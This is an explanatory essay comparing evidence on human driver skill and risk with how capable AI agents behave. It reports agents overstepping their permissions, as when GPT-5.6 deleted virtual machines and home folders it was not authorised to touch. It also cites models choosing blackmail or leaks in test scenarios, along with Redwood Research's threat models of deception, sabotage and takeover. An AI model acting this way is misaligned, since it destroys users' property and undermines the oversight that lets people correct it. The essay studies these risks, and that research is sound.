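Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a model can judge each version in hundreds of separate conversations, with no memory of the other version. A student who has read about the dangerous German car can't judge the Ford as if for the first time, so researchers have to compare different students. The difference between the model's average answers to the two versions gives a bias score for that model, which researchers can compare with its general capability.

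Even a model that does well on such problems may not apply the same judgement when it acts as an agent. If someone had asked GPT-5.6 whether permission to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 also covered machines 5, 6 and 7, it might well have answered correctly. To avoid deleting 5, 6 and 7, it had to consider that question without being asked, before running its clean-up.

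## When more skill leads to more risk

Nearly all of the evidence so far compares different people, so it can't show what happens when one person becomes more able. A driver who takes a course in car control may use her new skill to avoid accidents or to drive faster. Studies of training come closer, because they follow people whose skill has increased or look at people who have made unusual efforts to acquire it.

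### Racing drivers on public roads

In the early 1970s the US road safety agency was considering a "Master Driver's License", which would give special privileges to highly skilled drivers. An editor of the magazine *Road & Track* had claimed that the licensed racer was "far safer than ordinary chaps". Williams and O'Neill (1974) tested this claim in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, using official records of crashes and offences on public roads.

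One study compared 447 people in Florida, New York and Texas who held a national racing licence in 1971 with 1,053 other drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers had more crashes per person in all three states. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance in New York (p = 0.001) and Florida (p = 0.02), but it plausibly is in Texas (p > 0.10). The racing drivers also had more speeding offences in every state (p < 0.001), while the differences in other moving offences could easily be due to chance.

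The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans notes in *Driver behavior* (2004) that the racing drivers drove further than the others, but that this did not explain all of the difference. However, the evidence on distance was limited to one year and a subgroup in New York.

Selection is a bigger problem, because people who enjoy taking risks may be more likely to take up racing. Evans concedes that racers might have crashed even more without their skill, although he finds this improbable. In *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, Heesch and Ng (2017) review later surveys in which people involved in motor sport tended to seek thrills and to think speeding acceptable. They also point out that most of the offences in the 1974 study happened before 1971, the year for which the researchers knew who held a racing licence. Some of the drivers may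 therefore have had their crashes before they learned to race.

A newer survey, *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions* (2017), compared people who drove similar distances. Heesch and Ng asked 3,050 Australian motor sport participants about the previous five years, and 17% had been the driver in a collision. The researchers compared them with two groups of other drivers in each of three bands of annual distance. Five of the six comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the sixth the motor sport participants were more likely to have had a collision. The answers were self-reported, and motor sport organisations helped to fund the work, but any bias in favour of racers was not enough to make them look safer than other drivers. Racing skill probably doesn't make people much safer on public roads, though the evidence that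 it makes them more dangerous is weak.

### Courses for ordinary drivers

Random assignment removes the problem of selection. In the best-known trial, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned over 16,000 high school students to a 70-hour driving course, a 21-hour course or no course. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021) describes two conflicting analyses of the results. The first found that both courses improved driving skill, and that trained drivers had fewer crashes than untrained drivers in their first six months with a licence, but not in the next 18. The second accounted for differences in how many students got a licence and how much they drove. It found that students who took the 70-hour course had more crashes and offences than untrained students, and that the 21-hour course made no difference.

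Both courses led more students to get a licence, and to get it sooner, so any gain in safety per mile had to make up for more teenagers driving.

New Zealand made this trade-off explicit by letting young drivers who completed an approved course get a full licence after 12 months on a restricted one, instead of 18. Overall, trained and untrained drivers crashed at similar rates. Drivers who took a course but still waited the full 18 months had 45% lower odds of a crash than untrained drivers, but they were probably more cautious to begin with, so the course probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Quebec, drivers who had taken a course to get a shorter wait or cheaper insurance later had 14.8 crashes per 100 drivers, compared with 5.7 among those who had taken it to learn.

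*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviews the largest body of trials on drivers who already have a licence. It covers 24 randomised trials, all but one of them American. The relative risks below compare drivers who received education with drivers who did not, so 0.98 means those who received it were 2% less likely to crash.

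| Outcome | Trials | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offences | 19 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Crashes | 15 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.41 |

Some of these comparisons included about 300,000 drivers, enough to rule out even a modest reduction in crashes. But the result is weak evidence about skill, because 20 of the 24 trials tested remedial education for drivers with bad records, and sometimes that education was just a letter or a manual. Many trials were also badly run. In one, 32% of the drivers who should have been in the control group received the training anyway, which would hide part of any effect.

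Skid training is a better test, since it teaches a specific technical skill. According to International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training*, Norway required all novice drivers to take a slippery-road course until the end of the 1980s, so the results are unlikely to reflect who chose to take it. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the course increased men's accident risk for a couple of years when they took it in the second phase of their training. A night-driving course in the same phase reduced men's risk. Neither course affected women's risk or had any effect when drivers took it during basic training.

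Christensen and Glad (1996) then studied a similar course for drivers of heavy vehicles. They compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who had not, compared each group's risk on slippery and dry roads, and ran a regression on accident involvement. All three methods indicated a higher risk after the course, but only the first result was statistically significant. They concluded that the course clearly did not reduce accidents and might increase them.

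Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990 and designed the course to emphasise avoiding slippery roads. A survey of about 30,000 drivers who got their licences just before or just after the change found no significant effect on slippery-road crashes. In Maryland, 234 teenagers who took a 90-minute skid course had more crashes than untrained drivers in some analyses and fewer in others.

Some of these courses may increase confidence more than skill. In a small Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 53 learners to practise skid control or to experience how unpredictable skids are. A week later the two groups were equally skilled, but those who had practised skid control rated themselves more highly and were more likely to overestimate their ability. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV argues in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* that skid courses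 are too short to make the right reactions automatic, but long enough to convince drivers that they have mastered skids. If so, the Norwegian results show the danger of believing oneself skilled rather than of being skilled. Confidence doesn't always lead to crashes, though, since the Finnish course also made drivers more confident.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to feeling safer. A driver who has learned to control a skid may go out on icy nights when he would once have stayed home. His risk in any given situation falls, but he gets into more dangerous situations. Protective equipment can have the same effect. Evans reports that antilock brakes performed impressively on test tracks but were associated with a large increase in rollovers on real roads.

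Compensation is partial if it cancels some of the benefit and full if it cancels all of it. The difference shows up in expected harm, which equals opportunities × probability × severity. Suppose a driver makes 20 icy trips each winter, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash on each and average damage of $5,000 per crash. A course then halves his chance of crashing under the same conditions.

| | Icy trips | Chance of a crash per trip | Average damage | Expected damage per winter |
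|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 20 | 0.0010 | $5,000 | $100 |
| No compensation | 20 | 0.0005 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Partial compensation | 30 | 0.0005 | $5,000 | $75 |
| Full compensation | 40 | 0.0005 | $5,000 | $100 |
| More than full compensation | 40 | 0.0006 | $6,000 | $144 |

In the last row, the driver also drives faster, which makes crashes both more likely and more damaging. An examiner who tested him on a fixed route would find him twice as safe as before in all four cases. The driving course is still useful under full compensation, because the driver now makes twice as many trips for the same expected damage. Other people can also compensate, for example when users give a more reliable agent wider access.

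The more steeply risk rises with speed, the less a driver has to speed up to cancel the safety benefit of training. Evans describes a study of Adelaide streets with a 60 km/h limit, where the risk of a crash that sent someone to hospital roughly doubled with each extra 5 km/h. On that estimate, a driver whose training had halved his risk at every speed could lose the benefit by driving at 65 km/h instead of 60. But people who speed may be riskier drivers at any speed, so the study may overstate the effect of speed itself. Swedish studies of changes in average traffic speed suggest that serious-injury crashes rise with only the cube of speed. On that estimate, the driver would have to go about 76 km/h to cancel the benefit.

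### Who sets the conditions

Evans argues that driver training has had disappointing results because ordinary driving is "self-paced", meaning that drivers choose how difficult to make it. If he is right, skill should reduce accidents among people who can't choose the difficulty. Bus drivers are close to being in that position, because their employer sets the route and the timetable.

The evidence from bus drivers mostly supports him. A study of bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki from 1947 to 1973 found that their crash rates correlated strongly with their results on a series of performance tests. *Driver behavior* (1991), an earlier version of Evans's chapter, adds two smaller studies. Bus drivers in Calgary who processed information faster or better in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.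 These are also correlations, so the better drivers may also have been more careful. But the studies compare people who face similar hazards, which the Swedish conscript studies could not do.

Risk compensation can't always be complete, because seat belts, stronger cars and better roads have helped deaths per mile fall enormously over the past century. People can respond only to protection they notice, and they have a reason to respond only if taking more risk gets them something they want. A driver who feels in control on ice can make a journey he would otherwise have cancelled, whereas a seat belt offers no such obvious opportunity. This may also be why the Norwegian night-driving course helped, if it mostly showed drivers how little they could see.

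Measures that directly restrict the conditions leave less room for compensation. When the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974, the average speed on rural interstate highways fell from 63.4 to 57.6 mph. Deaths per mile on those highways fell by 34%, although drivers were no more skilled than in 1973. Part of the fall in deaths probably continued an existing trend, and the oil crisis also changed driving in other ways that year. But the fall is close to the 32% that the Swedish research would predict from the change in speed alone.

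### Training aimed at safety itself

Some training teaches people to recognise and avoid danger instead of handling it better. Denmark introduced a driving curriculum in 1986 that emphasised defensive driving and spotting hazards. In a survey of about 4,000 drivers, those who had followed the new curriculum had 17% fewer multiple-vehicle crashes and 31% fewer manoeuvring crashes in their first 18 months, after adjustment for how much they drove. Single-vehicle crashes did not change significantly, and the advantage disappeared after 18 months. Short courses in hazard perception usually improve where drivers look, but few studies have checked whether they prevent crashes.

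The broadest evidence on safety training comes from workplaces. Bisbey and colleagues combined 666 effects from 157 studies across different industries. The last column of the table converts their results into the percentage of untrained people whom the average trained person would outperform, assuming outcomes follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Untrained people outperformed |
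|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1.18 | 88% |
| Use of the training on the job | 0.61 | 73% |
| Safety indicators overall | 0.26 | 60% |
| Organisational safety | 0.20 | 58% |
| Individual health and well-being | 0.15 | 56% |

The effect on behaviour is about half the effect on knowledge, and the effect on health and well-being, the category closest to injuries, is about an eighth. This pattern can arise without risk compensation, because luck strongly influences who gets hurt and so increases the standard deviation by which researchers divide the effect.

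In the earlier example, which averages 0.1 accidents per person a year, the standard deviation of the yearly counts is about 0.32. Training that halved everyone's accident rate would lower the average by 0.05, or only 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 can therefore represent a large reduction in accidents, although scores for health and well-being cover more than accidents and may depend less on luck. By the same conversion, the 2% reduction in crashes that Ker and colleagues found would be an effect of about 0.006.

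Bisbey and colleagues found that both safety training and technical training improved safety, while remedial education for drivers achieved very little even though much of it was about driving safely. The effect of a course may depend as much on what happens afterwards as on what it teaches. A worker usually returns to a job where a supervisor sets the tasks and can object to shortcuts, while a driver decides alone how fast to go. Who is at risk also seems to matter, since safety training had weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the organisation than when it aimed to protect employees.

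## What the human evidence predicts for models, and where the comparison fails

The findings about people suggest four predictions for agents, each of which evidence about models could contradict.

| Prediction for models | Basis in people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| On the same tasks, more capable models make fewer errors per action | Injuries become rarer as test scores rise, and bus drivers who process information better tend to crash less | Strong and weak models delete the wrong folder equally often |
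| Violations depend more on disposition and setting than on capability | Ability has almost no average link with misconduct at work, while personality and safety climate predict unsafe behaviour | Equally capable models break rules at the same rate, however developers train and instruct them |
| More capable models' violations are harder to notice | Abler workers admit to at least as much misconduct as others, but supervisors notice slightly less | Monitors catch the same share of violations from every model |
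| Total harm can rise while the rate of hazardous actions falls | Drivers who gain skill may go out in worse conditions | Users give more capable models no more work or access than weaker ones |

In Harris's samples, ability restrained impulsive people but made almost no difference to dependable ones. If models are similar, capability should reduce violations mainly in models whose training left them inclined to break rules.

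To test the prediction about detection, researchers need a complete record of what agents did as well as a record of what monitors noticed. With only the monitors' record, they can't tell whether a drop in recorded violations means that agents committed fewer or that monitors missed more, which is also the problem with supervisors' reports on workers.

### Costs, training and copies

A driver who crashes may be hurt or lose his licence, so he has a selfish reason to use his skill to avoid crashes. But when an agent deletes a folder, the user bears the whole loss. Safety training for people had weaker effects when it aimed to protect outsiders, which suggests that people take more care when they are at risk themselves.

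*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that an artificial agent need not value its survival for its own sake, and that losing one copy might not matter to software that can copy itself exactly. Bostrom adds that an agent with almost any long-term goal would still have a reason to keep running, because otherwise it couldn't pursue the goal. Such an agent might avoid causing harm that would get it shut down, but it would have just as much reason to cause the harm and hide it.

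This weakens the idea that ability reduces misconduct by helping agents foresee the consequences. For a model, the closest equivalent to a cashier's risk of being fired is training in which developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect. That training could teach the model to avoid harm or only to avoid detection.

People's ability and character develop together, in the same families and schools, and employers then select for both, so it is hard to tell how much of the link between test scores and injuries comes from ability itself. Developers shape both in a model through training, and they can change one without changing the other much. A correlation between capability and safety across models may therefore reflect developers' priorities. For example, if the companies with the largest models also spend the most on safety training, more capable models will look safer even if capability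 contributes nothing. They will look more dangerous if developers make newer models more capable by rewarding them for finishing tasks by any means.

Copies of a model share its faults, whereas a company's employees have different weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 employees get the same ambiguous command, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About 10 will misread it. If 1,000 identical copies of a model get the command and all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of errors is 10 in both cases, but only the copies have a realistic chance of making 1,000 errors at once. Real copies vary more than this, because their outputs are partly random and users give them different instructions. Still, GPT-5.6's deletions of home folders were a repeated fault of this kind.

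Copies also make hazardous actions easier to measure. Luck limits how strongly anything can correlate with one person's accidents in a year (to 0.16 in the earlier example), but researchers can run the same model as often as they can afford. Suppose models average one hazardous action per 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of half that rate between models. If researchers run each model 100,000 times, the expected counts average 100 with a standard deviation of 50, and the highest possible correlation is:

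**50 ÷ √(100 + 50²) = 0.98**

We should therefore expect larger correlations among models than among people, even if ability matters equally for both. The estimates will still be imprecise if researchers compare only a dozen models, no matter how many times they run each one.

### Do benchmark scores share a general factor?

The comparison between general mental ability and general capability makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*.

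Researchers often summarise such correlations with the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In people, it typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation in cognitive test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the general factor at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 65.6%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses only benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captures about half of the variation.

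These percentages depend slightly on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, then with k tests:

**share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k**

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests and 51% for forty. The number of tests therefore has too small an effect to explain Krakauer's 90%, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9.

Mixing generations of models is a bigger problem, because it can make unrelated scores correlate. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated within each generation, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the next generation scores 20 points higher on both, on average. If we pool equal numbers of models from the two generations, the gap between generations contributes a variance of 100 to each score, and the differences within generations contribute 25. The correlation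 between mathematics and coding is then 100 ÷ 125, or 0.80. Any safety score that changes between generations would also correlate with capability, whatever caused the change.

Krakauer partly avoids this by analysing periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to show that the general factor is weakening.

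Epoch AI also found a small second component, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. That affects the prediction about errors, because in a contingent world a model could improve greatly at science questions without becoming any more careful with a delete command, unless its developer worked on that too.

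Generations of models probably differ far more in ability than the people in any of the human studies, but nobody can say by how many standard deviations. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that capability has no natural unit, so a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. If each standard deviation of ability cut injuries by 20%, and a new generation were the equivalent of five standard deviations more able, injuries would fall by two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the figure of five is invented, and the human studies don't show that the 20% reduction holds outside the human range.

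### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

If violations depend mostly on disposition, developers need a way to measure it. Much of the research on people used questionnaires, which are easy to give to a model.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 12 models, then tested them for risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Telling models to play an agreeable character sharply raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed their sycophancy.

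The questions may have been too general, since broad traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they were going to test, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy at 0.40 on average, similar to the correlation in people. But a model can then see its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When the questions and the test were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The results from separate conversations are the relevant ones for an agent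 at work, which will rarely have a questionnaire in the same conversation.

These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings. A company choosing an agent needs to know whether a model that describes itself as cautious is more cautious than other models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Volunteers' ratings of the models' responses had an average correlation of 0.51 with AI judges' ratings, but only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. For caution, the correlation was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.16), so a strong positive link is unlikely.

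Models do have stable tendencies, however. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models, and found six traits that persisted across tasks. One was stating a plan before acting, which correlated at only 0.12 with the models' self-reported conscientiousness. Another, which the researchers called "responsible", measures the use of words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", so its steep decline in newer models doesn't necessarily mean that they act less responsibly.

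Some evidence suggests that self-reports can detect a drastic change. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful much more generally, and then tried to reverse the damage. Across 15 versions, self-reported harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with actual harmfulness. But after the attempted repair, the smaller models described themselves as much less harmful even though much of their harmful behaviour remained.

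Measuring a model's internal activity may work better than asking it questions. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that adjusting an internal feature linked to agreeableness changed a model's social behaviour roughly as the human research would predict. For now, the human findings on personality support observing a model's behaviour across many tasks, but not using questionnaires as a safety test.

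### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This skill is as useful to an agent that wants to count grains of sand as to one that wants to cure malaria. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a simple system that lacks the memory for complicated goals.

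The orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and goals to be correlated in practice, just as height and income could be correlated even though any height can go with any income. Readers often mistake it for the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises this reading and lists reasons why intelligent systems might tend to have benign goals. The simplest is that nearly all developers want benign systems and may succeed in building them. Another is that a system might have to acquire some social motives of its own to model social behaviour well.

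Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at reaching a given goal, but not for general intelligence, which they think includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless, and they ask what would stop a superintelligent system from doing the same. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent can reflect on its final goal and still keep it, because it will judge any replacement by the goal it already has. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would reject nature conservation as a new goal because adopting it would mean fewer paperclips. It might switch if it gained something by doing so, for example in a bargain with another powerful agent.

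Other critics think that intelligence brings values with it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is never neutral, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and puts the odds of that view being right at about 85%. Even if intelligence does bring values, they may not be the ones users need, because evolved values mostly serve the organism that has them.

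The thesis is a good argument against the idea that sufficient intelligence guarantees good conduct, but it is compatible with present agents taking hazardous actions more often, less often or equally often as they become more capable. Many violations also don't require a strange final goal. An agent whose only goal is to finish the user's task may delete a forbidden folder in order to finish it.

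### Why risk might grow with capability

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is mainly about the risk that models will strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Redwood Research expects this risk to grow as models improve, partly because more capable models can do more reasoning that nobody can read, which makes bad intentions harder to detect and train out. It also expects more of their capability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards results after many steps and which it thinks makes misalignment more likely.

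People will also use more capable models more often, give them wider access and check their work less. If such a model did work against its developers, it would be better at sabotaging security or escaping their control. In the identity for expected harm, the training methods and opaque reasoning raise the probability of a hazardous action, wider use raises the number of opportunities, and greater ability to do damage raises the severity.

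Redwood Research guesses that, at a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, models able to triple the speed of AI research would pose risks as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The figure rises to about 5% for models that speed research up tenfold, and to 25% for models that can fully automate it. Redwood Research calls these estimates very uncertain.

The claim about wider use is the best supported, because it doesn't depend on a model's motives and has a close parallel in drivers who use new skill to take harder trips. The claim about training is less certain, and it is more about how developers make models capable than about capability itself. Redwood Research expects substantially lower risk if models' reasoning stays readable, so two equally capable models could pose very different risks.

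More capable models understand instructions and consequences better, which is a good reason to expect fewer misjudgements from them. A better model than GPT-5.6 would be more likely to notice that its permission didn't cover the other virtual machines. But *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that agents do harm by exceeding the authority a user granted, and that the text a model sees doesn't contain the limits of that authority. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out who owns a virtual machine if nothing it can read contains the answer. It can stop and ask, but whether it does depends on its disposition as well as its intelligence.

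General capability may not even bring an understanding of what users want. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 14 models were almost equally good at a shopping task but differed nearly threefold in how well they identified what the user wanted. Models that were good at this in one field tended to be good at it in others, even after the researchers adjusted for capability.

A model can also know what it should do and not do it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment where models that did well on ordinary safety tests misbehaved once they were given email access and conflicting goals. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), two small models refused requests when they could only write text, but often carried out the same requests when they had tools. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, apparently recognised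 that some of its actions broke the rules, so understanding the rules better would probably not have stopped it.

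## Comparisons across models

Researchers can test these predictions by scoring many models on capability and safety and calculating the correlation between the two. This design resembles that of the studies of conscripts' test scores and injuries.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the safety benchmarks of the time. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variation in the scores, as the measure of capability. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behavior, and calculated its rank correlation with capability.

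"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" aims to expose "safetywashing", its term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a benchmark correlates at +0.80 with capability, a developer can score higher on it just by training a larger model. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
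|---|---|
| Judging everyday moral questions correctly | +0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Not relying on stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| Not giving in to a user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Not knowing facts that help to make weapons or attack computers | about −0.87 |

More capable models knew more about morality but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows improve with capability, while scores on tests of what it tends to do may not. The last row is negative but still fits this pattern, because it comes from a knowledge test on which correct answers count against the model.

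Training can change the relationship between capability and safety. Among base models, which have only learned to predict text, Ren and colleagues found that the more capable ones gave more harmful answers to direct harmful requests. The correlation between capability and safety ranged from −0.41 to −0.54, depending on the type of harm. Among chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions and usually to refuse some of them, it ranged from −0.37 to +0.24. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 in base models and +0.55 in chat models.

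The measured link between capability and safety also depends on how researchers score a behaviour. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

The paper's two versions report opposite results for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how often a model seeks power or harms others. One version reports correlations with capability of +0.46 to +0.55, meaning that more capable models behave better. The other reports −0.46 to −0.53. The figures are similar in size but opposite in sign, so one version has probably reversed the scale.

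Most of these benchmarks consist of questions and answers, which makes them weak evidence about agents.

### The 2026 audit of agent benchmarks

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues applied the same design to agents. They tested up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025. Instead of relying on the developers' figures for capability, they gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. They then compared this knowledge composite with three outcomes:

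- success on 40 multi-step retail tasks
- avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions, set in fictional scenarios that gave the model a motive for one or the other
- resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, in 50 forbidden requests that each came in three different disguises

After seeing the first results, they added newer models and repeated the last two tests.

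| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | Correlation after adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Success on retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The contrast between the first two rows is the firmest result. In the original panel, models with more knowledge did better work but also chose blackmail or leaks more often. The gap between the two correlations was about 1.0 (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5) and hardly changed when the researchers left out any one developer's models. So in that group of models, a buyer could not have used task performance as a guide to conduct.

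The individual correlations are much less certain. Even if two rankings have nothing to do with each other, their rank correlation will rarely be exactly zero. Its typical size depends on the number of models:

**standard deviation due to chance = 1 ÷ √(number of models − 1)**

The correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41 for seven models, 0.22 for 21 and 0.16 for 40. The correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which disappeared across 18, was therefore not strong evidence of a trade-off. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5, in either direction, in a quarter of them, about as many as unrelated rankings would produce.

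The figure of −0.44 for blackmail and leaks is two of these standard deviations below zero. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the interval for the later figure of −0.16 runs from −0.54 to +0.22. The data are therefore compatible with either a strong harmful link in the original models or no link at all.

It isn't clear that the link weakened, because the interval for the change between panels includes zero. The correlation among the 19 new models was +0.07, but it was +0.54 in the first batch of six and +0.01 in the second batch of 13, so these figures depend heavily on the models in the sample. If the link did weaken, developers may have since learned to train this behaviour out of their most capable models. A different mix of developers doesn't explain the weakening, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix still gave a median correlation of −0.17.

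For jailbreaks, the interval around +0.34 runs from +0.03 to +0.60. This is modest evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks better, although the change from the first panel could again be due to chance.

Capability is more clearly linked to recognising danger in other agents' work. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in the audit, tests whether a model can tell from other agents' records if they acted unsafely. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU scores, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only +0.16. The benchmark's official score is seriously flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

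### Equally capable models from different developers

Three models in the larger panel had almost the same knowledge score, but OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Differences this large between models of similar ability suggest that something other than capability strongly affects how safely a model acts.

Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each developer with at least four models.

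| Developer | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5 models) | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI (8 models) | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google (4 models) | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen (5 models) | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral (4 models) | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The more capable models behaved better on both tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but worse at Meta, Google and Mistral. We would expect this if some developers put more effort into the safety of their best models, but the groups are tiny. Four models would fall into exactly the reverse order by chance one time in 24, so even Mistral's correlation of −1.00 is weak evidence on its own.

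Differences in average safety between developers are better established. After the researchers removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, the developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of that in resisting jailbreaks. The roughly comparable figures for capability, calculated by squaring the correlations in the larger panel, are 3% and 12%.

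This supports the prediction that violations depend more on disposition and setting than on capability. It doesn't show what the safer developers did differently. The knowledge composite may also miss abilities that matter for agents. If so, some of the variation that seems to come from the developer really comes from capability.

### When failure looks like safety

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a fraud. The agent agrees, but gets the first command wrong and gives up. No harm results, so it is tempting to record this as a safe outcome. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, does so. It gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores safety as one minus the share of each task that the agent completes. In effect:

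**measured safety = 1 − (share of requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed)**

An incompetent model can therefore score well even if it is willing to do harm. The table shows an invented example in which a weak and a strong model each receive 100 harmful requests.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 20 | 60 |
| Tries and fails | 60 | 4 |
| Tries and succeeds | 20 | 36 |
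| **Safety if failed attempts count as safe** | **80%** | **64%** |
| Safety if failed attempts count as unsafe | 20% | 60% |
| Safety if failed attempts are left out | 50% | 62.5% |

The weak model attempts harm on 80 requests and the strong model on 40, yet the first scoring rule rates the weak model as safer. The other two rules give the opposite ranking.

This artefact alone can produce a negative correlation between capability and measured safety. If every model attempts half of all harmful requests, and the success rate on those attempts rises with capability from 20% in the weakest model to 90% in the strongest, then measured safety (the share of harmful requests not completed) falls from 90% to 55%. The rank correlation between capability and measured safety is then −1, even though all the models are equally willing to attempt harmful requests.

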